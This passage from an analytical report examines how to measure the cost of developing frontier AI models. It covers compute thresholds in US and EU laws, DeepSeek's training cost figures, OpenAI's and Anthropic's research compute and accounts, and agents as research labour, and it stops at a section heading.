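SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. It has no training-cost test. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is much easier to check than the cost of a training run and gives some indication of whether a company can afford to comply. But a well-funded start-up with little revenue could spend $1 billion on a model and avoid those duties.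 According to the act's findings, smaller companies' models may also come to pose catastrophic risks, which might then require further legislation.

New York's legislature initially followed SB 1047 in using a spending test. Its version of the RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train. The student model in the earlier distillation example, at $4.2 million, would have been just under that threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to replace the spending test with California's revenue test. She said this would give the two states a common standard.

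The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though its developer can argue otherwise. The act's recitals describe cumulative training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. An annex lets the Commission use estimated training cost, together with training time or energy use, to gauge the amount of compute. To do this, the Commission has to know the price the developer paid per unit of computing. A $10 million training run would use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s rented at $2 an hour, which is below the threshold, but about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if Google ran it on its own Ironwood chips, which is above it.

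## Whether staff, experiments and failed runs belong in the cost of a model

The prices so far cover only the chip-hours of a single successful run. Development cost also includes the experiments before that run, failed runs, data, evaluation and the pay of research staff. By this measure, the model from the example run of 10^26 FLOP costs about three times as much, or about ten times as much if the total includes a share of its developer's general research.

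### The case for counting each item

Failed runs belong in the total because no developer can pay only for the successes. If half of all attempts at the example run failed just before the end, a developer would pay for two attempts on average, or $280 million, per finished model. But counting failures also makes the cost depend partly on luck. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a very stable run, in which the model's error never jumped beyond recovery and the engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy. A developer that followed the same recipe with worse luck would report a higher cost for much the same model.

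Developers use experiments to plan the final training run. Researchers train small models to compare designs and predict how a large one will behave, so that the company doesn't risk $140 million on an untested design. A developer that runs too few experiments will probably lose more large runs, so a cost that included failed runs but not experiments would count those losses while omitting what a more careful developer spent to avoid them.

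Evaluation helps a developer choose between versions of a model and decide whether to release it. Evaluation doesn't count towards the AI Act's compute total, but it uses chips and staff, so a measure of resources should include it.

Data costs can include licences, computing for synthetic text and pay for people who write or check examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. Creating its set of about 800,000 worked answers took 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000. Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning and checked the results, but DeepSeek's published cost covers only chip-hours.

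Leaving out staff costs makes a developer look more efficient than it is whenever its staff reduce what it spends on computing. If engineers spend a year raising utilisation from 40% to 50%, the example run costs $112 million instead of $140 million. A figure without salaries reflects the $28 million saving but omits the engineers' pay for that year.

### Research that serves several models

Much of this spending doesn't belong to any one model, which is the main objection to development cost as a measure. DeepSeek-V3 uses two design techniques that DeepSeek had already tested in its predecessor, V2. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and R1 started from V3's base model. Charging the full cost of the research behind V2 to each of V2, V3 and R1 would count it three times.

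A company can easily add up its research spending, but any rule for dividing the total among models is a convention. It could divide the total equally, in proportion to the cost of each model's final training run, or in proportion to each model's revenue. It could also charge all research spending since the last release to the next model.

The incremental cost of a model is what the company would have saved by not making it, which avoids dividing shared costs among models. It includes the model's own trial runs, failed attempts and evaluation, but not research the company would have done anyway. It is the most defensible figure for a single model, although it depends on a guess about what the company would otherwise have done, and the incremental costs of all the company's models add up to less than it spent.

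### The four-model study

Cottier and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to estimate development cost, covering GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Their range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run's compute has a median of 2.2 and rests on a few cases:

| Evidence | Total compute, as a multiple of the final run |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, counting only its smaller versions | 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | about 1.5 |
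| OPT-175B, its developers' estimate | about 2 |
| BLOOM, counting its smaller versions | about 2.7 |

GPT-3's true multiple must be higher than 1.14, because that figure excludes failures and other experiments. None of the cases reaches the upper limit of 4, which is based on a judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

To estimate staff costs, the researchers started with the contributors named in each model's paper. They assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full time on the model, with a median of 20%, and multiplied that share by annual pay and the length of the project. They took pay figures from two websites that collect compensation data. Including taxes, benefits and equity (shares in the company), the median was $330,000 a year, with a 90% interval of $210,000 to $690,000.

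The GPT-4 Technical Report lists 284 contributors, but any estimate of what they cost depends mostly on a guess about how much of their time they spent on the model. If each spent 20%, they would amount to 57 full-time staff costing about $19 million a year. At 5%, the figures would be 14 staff and $5 million, and at 80%, 227 staff and $75 million.

Staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost across the four models with equity included, and 19% to 33% without it, though the paper gives 21% instead of 19% in one place. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of the cost with equity included, and energy for the rest. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, as the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

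The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and the researchers think it is unusually high. Google's TPUs made the hardware cheap, and the Gemini paper credits 941 people. The researchers therefore assumed different workloads for different roles. For the 428 people listed as "Contributors", they assumed a median of about 1% of full time, equivalent to about four full-time staff in total. At the 20% used for the other models, the total would have been 86, adding about $27 million a year, nearly as much as the $30 million estimated for the final run. Companies also differ in whom they credit, so a longer list of authors can raise a model's estimated cost.

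The study's staff shares are based on amortised computing costs, so the figure to use for the example run is $110 million. Multiplying this by the median multiple of 2.2 gives $242 million of computing for development. If staff make up 29% of the total development cost, they add $99 million, bringing the total to $341 million. This is only a rough guide, since the researchers warn against applying their staff shares to later models.

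### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million: $5.328 million for the main stage, $238,000 for extending the model to longer texts and $10,000 for the final stage. This total excludes earlier research and experiments.

Many readers missed or omitted that exclusion. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the figure and describes it as one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. A passage in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on long-form writing with language models, gives V3's cost as R1's, compares it with more than $100 million for GPT-4 and calls it a fraction of the "development investment". CTV News reports that investors sold technology shares in response to DeepSeek's releases in January 2025 because they feared that cheaper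 models could threaten Nvidia and other leading companies.

DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train even on a fair comparison, but the gap was much smaller than a factor of fifty. Epoch AI estimates that the final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $50 million, at a similar price per chip-hour. The Llama run therefore cost about nine times as much as V3's and used about 11.5 times the compute.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's own training cost later in 2025, as $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours. About two thirds of this, $202,000, was spent on R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for 198 hours. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's answers to help create R1's first training examples. The rest was $10,000 for creating data and $82,000 for training R1 itself. R1's figure is broader than V3's in one respect, because it includes a preparatory model. But DeepSeek gave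 no cost for its preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the total also leaves out the base model, which cost about another $6 million.

The new $294,000 figure caused the same confusion as the old one. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. But the $294,000 was the cost of improving an existing model, and Amodei's projection was for a complete future one.

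The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Such large differences suggest that the estimates include different costs. Applying the four-model study's range to V3 gives only $7 million to $22 million for computing, so an estimate in the hundreds of millions must include much more, such as purchased hardware or years of company-wide research.

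| Figure | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | R1-Zero, data creation and R1 | What did it cost to add reasoning to a finished base model? |
| $5.576 million | V3's official training | What would it cost to repeat V3's training with the recipe in hand? |
| About $5.9 million | V3's base model and R1 together | How much computing went into the runs behind R1? |
| $7 million to $22 million | V3's final run multiplied by 1.2 to 4 | How much might V3's own experiments have added? |
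| About $82 million | 2,048 chips at the example's $40,000 each | What would a newcomer pay for the cluster? |

Investors in January 2025 most needed to know the cost of creating a company that can make DeepSeek-V3, and none of these figures measures that.

### How OpenAI divided its computing in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute. The estimate starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research computing, and said OpenAI was spreading the research computing cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so the $1 billion charge implied $2 billion of actual spending. Adding this to the $3 billion for training gave $5 billion of R&D compute.

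Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025, using a range of FLOP values for every model except GPT-4.5.

| Use of computing, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | about 7% |
| Experiments and other research | about $4.5 billion | about two thirds |
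| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | about a quarter |

These figures are uncertain because the last quarter of 2024 was a projection and Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. If OpenAI spread research computing over three years instead of two, R&D compute would be $6 billion. The estimate for the video generator Sora Turbo alone ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Still, final runs would remain a minority of R&D compute even if they had cost four times the estimate.

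*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, it falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

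Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, with a share of 12.3%. Its true share may be lower, because that figure leaves out research on hardware that Z.ai owns. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

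Total spending on R&D compute was about 4 times the cost of final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI. The four-model study's range only goes up to 4 times, mainly because it covers work towards one model, while the company figures include basic research and models that were never released.

A model's cost also depends on how shared research is divided among models, as OpenAI's 2024 figures show. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million at the midpoint of Epoch AI's ranges. If each model is assigned research costs in proportion to the cost of its final run, GPT-4.5 accounts for four fifths of the $5 billion, or $4.1 billion. If OpenAI's main releases (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Sora Turbo and the o-series of reasoning models) split the research costs equally, GPT-4.5 costs $1.3 billion.

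### What the final run still measures

A company that spends $140 million on the example run would spend about $1.5 billion on R&D compute in total at OpenAI's ratio, or about $620 million at MiniMax's. The final run's cost is therefore a poor guide to the size of the research programme behind it, even when the estimate is exact.

If the ratio of total R&D compute spending to final-run cost stayed constant, both would grow at the same rate and the final-run trend wouldn't be distorted. But if the ratio doubled over two years while the cost of final runs grew 3.5-fold a year, total R&D compute spending would grow 4.9-fold a year, and the final-run trend would miss much of the increase. GPT-5 suggests that the ratio can rise, since its final run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's R&D budget grew. No consistent series for a single company yet shows how fast the ratio is changing.

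The final run's share of the total also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Denain and Wu caution that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If the example's developer had OpenAI's ratio and its other research ran at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the final run would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the FLOP.

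Counting only the final training run is still the right way to estimate what a competitor with the recipe would have to spend. It is also the easiest method to apply consistently across developers, which is probably why most of the data uses it. R&D compute plus research pay is a better measure of a company's total effort, and it doesn't require dividing shared research between models.

### Shares and very large pay offers

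Employees are partly paid in equity, so the staff part of development cost depends on the developer's share price. At the four-model study's medians, equity is about $130,000 of an employee's $330,000. If the share price of the developer in the example triples before employees receive their shares, the same work raises the staff bill from $99 million to $178 million, and staff go from 29% to 42% of development cost.

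US accounting rules generally fix the cost of a share grant at its value on the day the company awards it, so the company's accounts would still show the lower figure. The later value may be a better measure of what the company gives up, since existing shareholders could have sold those shares at the new price. Cottier and colleagues consider their pay estimates particularly unreliable for small, young companies, whose shares are hard to value.

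Very large offers to individuals create a similar problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Spread over four years, one such bonus costs $25 million a year, as much as 76 employees at the study's median pay. Much of that money pays for moving a person with scarce skills from one company to another. Like Nvidia's profit margin, it belongs in a measure of willingness to pay but is a poor indicator of how much research took place.

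In the available company figures for 2025, staff still cost less than R&D compute. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's staff costs at $48 million in the first nine months of the year, against $142 million for R&D compute. Z.ai's were $72 million in the first half, against $183 million. Staff thus made up 25% and 28% of the combined costs, slightly below the four-model study's range, even though these figures cover all employees and include share-based pay. At Anthropic, staff and all other non-computing expenses came to $2.9 billion, against $4.1 billion for R&D compute, so the equivalent share was at most 41%. There is no comparable split for OpenAI. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports about $19 billion for research and development, which combines pay with computing.

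### AI agents as research staff

In 2026, the computing bill began to include some research labour, done by AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the figure reached $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

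Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, also values this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Earlier growth was nearly as fast. Median use in OpenAI's research department, measured by the amount of text the agents produced, grew 56-fold from November 2025 to June 2026, doubling about every 1.2 months.

At list price, $2,400 of computing a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, nearly twice the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used for a researcher's total pay. OpenAI's cost is lower than the list price. At a gross margin of 50%, which Epoch AI considered plausible for OpenAI's services in 2024, the computing would cost $300,000 a year, still close to a researcher's pay. When chips are scarce, the list price may be closer to the true cost, because OpenAI forgoes revenue by not selling that computing to customers.

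The $99 million staff bill in the example pays for 300 person-years. If each of those researchers used agents at the median rate for OpenAI, the agents would add $180 million at list prices, which is more than the cost of the human staff or the final run's amortised cost of $110 million. Development cost would rise from $341 million to $521 million, and the human share would fall from 29% to 19%. An analyst who saw only those shares might conclude that research labour had become less important, even though the agents had added to it.

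List prices also introduce some double counting. They include a margin that helps OpenAI recover what it spent developing the agents, so counting agents at list price adds part of an older model's development cost to the new model's cost.

More agent use doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research. Agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed about three quarters of the complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power available by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

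The operation count for a final run excludes the FLOP that AI agents use to write code and analyse experiments, because the Commission's rules treat this work as exploratory research. A dollar figure for R&D compute should include its cost, provided the company records its internal use of agents as research. If the company records that use with the computing that serves customers, neither measure includes it.

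The sums are probably still small beside OpenAI's computing budget. Two thousand researchers at the median rate would use $1.2 billion a year at list prices, about 2% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI reports OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Five more monthly doublings would raise the annual total to $38 billion, so the growth will have to slow soon. Even at today's level, comparing research pay in 2023 and 2026 without counting agents would miss most of what OpenAI now spends on the median researcher's work.

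## What company accounts show about spending on AI development

Company accounts are the most direct source for a developer's spending on R&D compute and research pay, but accountants sort spending by its effect on profit, so the same computing can appear under several headings. The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public, show one leading developer's spending in much more detail than press reports did.

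### Where computing appears

| Item | What the company records | Weakness as a measure of development effort |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development expense | Pay, computing and other research costs of the period | Mixes people with computing |
| Cost of revenue | The cost of serving customers, including computing | Mostly not development |
| Capital expenditure | Cash paid for chips, servers and buildings | Pays for several years of use |
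| Depreciation | The part of earlier purchases charged to the period | Depends on the life the company assumes |
| Leases | The right to use equipment for a fixed term, and a debt for the future rent | Can split the cost between depreciation and interest |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts to buy computing in future | Not yet spent |

Some of these items overlap. If a company owns its chips, it records their depreciation under research expense when researchers use them and under cost of revenue when the chips serve customers. Adding depreciation to those two totals counts the chips twice, and adding capital expenditure as well counts them a third time.

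A company's spending on a cluster depends on whether it buys or rents the chips. The 29,250 H100s in the example cost $1.17 billion to buy, or $512 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. At 40% utilisation, they perform 3.65 × 10^26 FLOP a year, whoever owns them.

| | Rents for three years | Buys, assumes a three-year life | Buys, assumes a six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, first year | None | $1.17 billion | $1.17 billion |
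| Rent or depreciation, first year | $512 million | $390 million | $195 million |
| Purchase commitment left after first year | $1.02 billion | None | None |
| Rent or depreciation, fourth year | None | None | $195 million |

Part of the difference is real, because the rent also covers electricity, a building and the provider's profit, and the rest comes from accounting. An analyst would conclude that the renter had no computing by looking only at capital expenditure, but would rank the renter well above both owners by looking only at first-year expense.

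Press reports often quote earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). The renter's $512 million lowers its EBITDA, but an owner's depreciation doesn't. Two developers with identical clusters and sales could therefore report EBITDA nearly half a billion dollars apart.

If a company leases hardware for most of its useful life, US accounting rules normally treat the lease much like a purchase with borrowed money, and the company reports depreciation and interest instead of rent. Interest is not deducted from operating profit, so a developer that replaced a cloud contract with this kind of lease could report a higher operating profit for the same computing at the same price.

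This may soon affect Anthropic's figures. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the sites and power for data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing in them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

### How a longer chip life lowers the cost

Epoch AI prices a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, of which roughly $24 billion is for servers and networking. With straight-line depreciation, that hardware costs its owner $6 billion a year over a four-year life, or $4 billion over a six-year life.

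The yearly charge drops further when a company lengthens its estimate of the hardware's life partway through. Suppose it planned to write off a $24 billion data centre over four years, then decides after two that the hardware will last six. It has $12 billion left to write off over four years, so the yearly charge falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. If it opens a second, identical data centre at the same time, that adds $4 billion a year. Its total depreciation rises by only 17%, from $6 billion to $7 billion, although its computing capacity has doubled.

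The hardware still costs $24 billion over the full life of each data centre. Assuming a longer life only moves the cost to later years, and the company may have to write off the remaining value at once if the chips become obsolete early. Analysts who compare companies that own their hardware should therefore apply the same assumed life to all of them, even if the result differs from the published depreciation.

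### Anthropic's operating costs and its net loss

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added unaudited third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
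|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 2.3 | 8.9 | nearly 10 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 13.0 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Compute and infrastructure is the most useful line for measuring effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts this expense at $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2026 figure was just over half of Anthropic's operating expenses for the period.

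Average compute spending per quarter more than doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, but the average net loss per quarter fell from about $40 billion to $23 billion.

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and the lender can convert the loan into shares now worth $100 million. If the share price triples, those shares are worth $300 million. If the company reports the notes at their current value, it records the extra $200 million as a loss, although it hasn't spent that money on chips or anything else.

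In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded losses of $72.4 billion from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion from revaluing agreements to sell such notes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also attributes the first-half loss to the company's rising value. A higher valuation may help Anthropic pay for future computing, but the resulting losses don't measure the computing it used.

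Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion against revenue of $17 billion, so its operations can explain only $0.6 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, correctly names the notes as the main cause, while Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the loss largely to computing costs. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press, also show a net loss much larger than the operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's operating loss as $20.9 billion and its net loss as $60.4 billion.

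Operating expenses can include costs unrelated to AI development. Anthropic's third-quarter total included $1.07 billion of share-based pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The company's adjusted operating margin excludes both, which raises it from −3% to 15%. A measure of development effort should include the share-based pay, since it compensates employees for their work, but leave out the donation charges, which don't fund research.

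Excluding only the donations, the total for the quarter was about $15.5 billion. Nearly $10 billion of this was for computing and $1.07 billion was share-based pay. The remaining amount, about $4.5 billion, covered cash pay and everything else, such as offices and marketing.

### How much of the computing was for development

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's cost of revenue at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is the most the company could have spent on computing for customers, so at least $6.5 billion (73%) of its $8.9 billion in computing spending was recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

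Most of the $6.5 billion probably went to training and experiments, but some may have gone to other computing, such as serving free users, which a company can record as marketing. The 73% is therefore a minimum for computing outside cost of revenue and an approximate figure for R&D compute.

Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That can't be right as described, because the company spent $8.9 billion on computing for all purposes. The $9.7 billion is more likely its whole research and development expense, including pay. If all $6.5 billion of the computing spending outside cost of revenue went to research, about $3.2 billion would remain for research staff and other research costs.

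Anthropic's margin rose sharply as its sales grew. Its cost of revenue increased by 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the earlier period, or nearly 90% of revenue. In the later period it was 15% of revenue, which matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Computing spending per dollar of revenue, a ratio the company watches closely, also fell. Parekh calculates that it was $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly computing bill rose about sixfold over that period, from $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion, so the falling ratio does not indicate falling effort.

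### What lay behind the fourfold growth

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Josh You of Epoch AI in November 2026, combines the filing with earlier figures. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's compute spending grew about threefold a year.

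OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. If Anthropic's bill stays at its third-quarter level for the rest of the year, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed. The threefold growth rate also fits the estimate of $6.8 billion for OpenAI's 2024 computing spending, since reaching $50 billion two years later would mean growing about 2.7 times a year.

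Serving customers can explain only a small part of the recent growth in Anthropic's computing spending. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, that spending rose by $6.6 billion and cost of revenue rose by about $1.4 billion, so paying customers account for at most 21% of the increase. From 2023 to the first half of 2026, total computing spending grew by a factor of 3.9 a year. The part outside cost of revenue would have grown most slowly if none of the 2023 computing served customers, and even then it would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

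Higher prices matter much more for the latest quarter. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not say how much more. The table shows what two possible premiums would imply if Anthropic had bought no short-term computing in the second quarter.

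| Assumed price of short-term computing | Premium paid in the third quarter | Share of the $4.4 billion rise from the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the multi-year price | $1.7 billion | 38% |
| 2 times the multi-year price | $2.5 billion | 57% |

If short-term computing was double the price, Anthropic's quarterly computing bill would have grown by only about a third at constant prices, instead of by nearly 80%. If some of the second quarter's computing was also short-term, prices had a smaller effect on growth.

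Over the three years since mid-2023, removing the same $2.5 billion lowers the growth rate only slightly, from about 4.3 to 3.9 times a year. Chip rents can't explain the longer trend either, since an H100 cost about as much to rent in October 2026 as in early 2023. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so Anthropic's computing measured in FLOP has probably grown faster than its spending.

The accounts don't show by how much, because they are in dollars and Anthropic uses a changing mix of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. $10 billion would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour, or about 50 at October's price of $2.74.

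### Checking estimates made before the filing

Before Anthropic filed, Epoch AI had estimated the company's 2025 spending from press reports, alongside figures from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai.

| $ million | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025, from press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) | 4,100 (42%) |
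| Computing for customers | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) | 2,700 (28%) |
| Staff | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) | 2,900 (30%), including other costs |
| Other | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) | Included above |
| Total | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

The two Chinese companies' totals are almost equal but cover different lengths of time. MiniMax spent about $190 million a year on R&D compute, and Z.ai about $370 million. Their revenues over the periods the totals cover were $53 million and $27 million, so investors funded nearly all of their spending. Epoch AI's comparison excludes financing costs and paper losses on financial liabilities, including the kind of charge that dominates Anthropic's net loss.

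For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a reported projection of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion EBITDA loss, which together imply $9.7 billion of expenses. Press reports also gave $4.1 billion for training. Epoch AI estimated the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue went on computing.

The filing supports Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. Anthropic spent about $1.4 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2025 and $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If spending grew steadily, the total for 2025 was about $6.7 billion. This check doesn't test how the estimate divides computing between research and serving customers.

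Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses was much too low. Actual revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Expenses were therefore at least $12.6 billion, about $3 billion more than the estimate. Much of the gap may be because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, and the version companies show investors often also excludes share-based pay.

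Staff and other costs would then be about $5.9 billion instead of $2.9 billion. Staff could therefore account for at most 59% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and R&D compute, rather than 41%. The true share is lower because the $5.9 billion also covers marketing, offices and any one-off charges, but the press-based figures clearly left out a large part of the company's non-computing costs.

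### Future commitments

As of the November amendment, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

The reported total depends heavily on what it includes. On the day of the original filing, Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion and Kahn at up to $750 billion, apparently because only Kahn counted chip leases. The total can also change within days. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

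Anthropic's commitments are better evidence of its willingness to pay than of its current development effort. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the money for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity. But some contracts run for up to 20 years, and Anthropic will use much of the capacity to serve customers. Adding the commitments to yearly expenses would also count the same computing twice, once when Anthropic signs a contract and again when it pays.

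Anthropic's signed contracts also give a rough check on whether recent growth can continue. About $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht, an average of $105 billion a year, or 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. If spending kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would spend $448 billion in about two years. The contracts therefore imply much slower growth unless Anthropic adds to them, as it has done repeatedly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) considers a lack of financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

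### Why the largest groups are harder to read

Google and Meta publish detailed accounts, but their AI laboratories are a small part of their businesses. Google buys chips for Google DeepMind, cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising. Meta buys them for its AI laboratory and for the AI that chooses what billions of people see on its platforms. Neither company's capital expenditure total shows how much it spent on chips for each use.

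Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing at the end of 2025. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives about 1.7 million from the power capacity that the company had disclosed for its data centres. Google DeepMind could therefore have had much less computing than OpenAI or much more, even though Google's total purchases are far better documented than OpenAI's.

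Capital expenditure also doesn't show which company uses the computing. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, the purchase appears in Google's capital expenditure and the rent in Anthropic's expenses. Adding the two counts the same chips twice, and treating all of Google's purchases as its own effort includes chips used for Anthropic's research. Conversely, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent chips, which it can use without buying them.

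Spending on a data centre also counts as capital expenditure long before any model is trained there. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2026, and that part of it was for future capacity, including data-centre leases and power contracts. Higher memory prices also raise capital expenditure without adding any computing capacity.

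Across the industry, capital expenditure indicates how much computing will become available in the next year or two and how much financial risk companies will take to get it. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Capital expenditure could double because of demand from cloud customers or advertising, with no increase in the size of training runs.

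## Forecasts built on training cost, and how they turned out

Since 2018, analysts have used training cost to forecast how long developers can keep enlarging their training runs. Each forecast includes up to three predictions: that growth in training compute must slow, when it will slow, and how much developers will spend on a single run. Several forecasters got one of these right and the others wrong.

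### Why the early trend had to break

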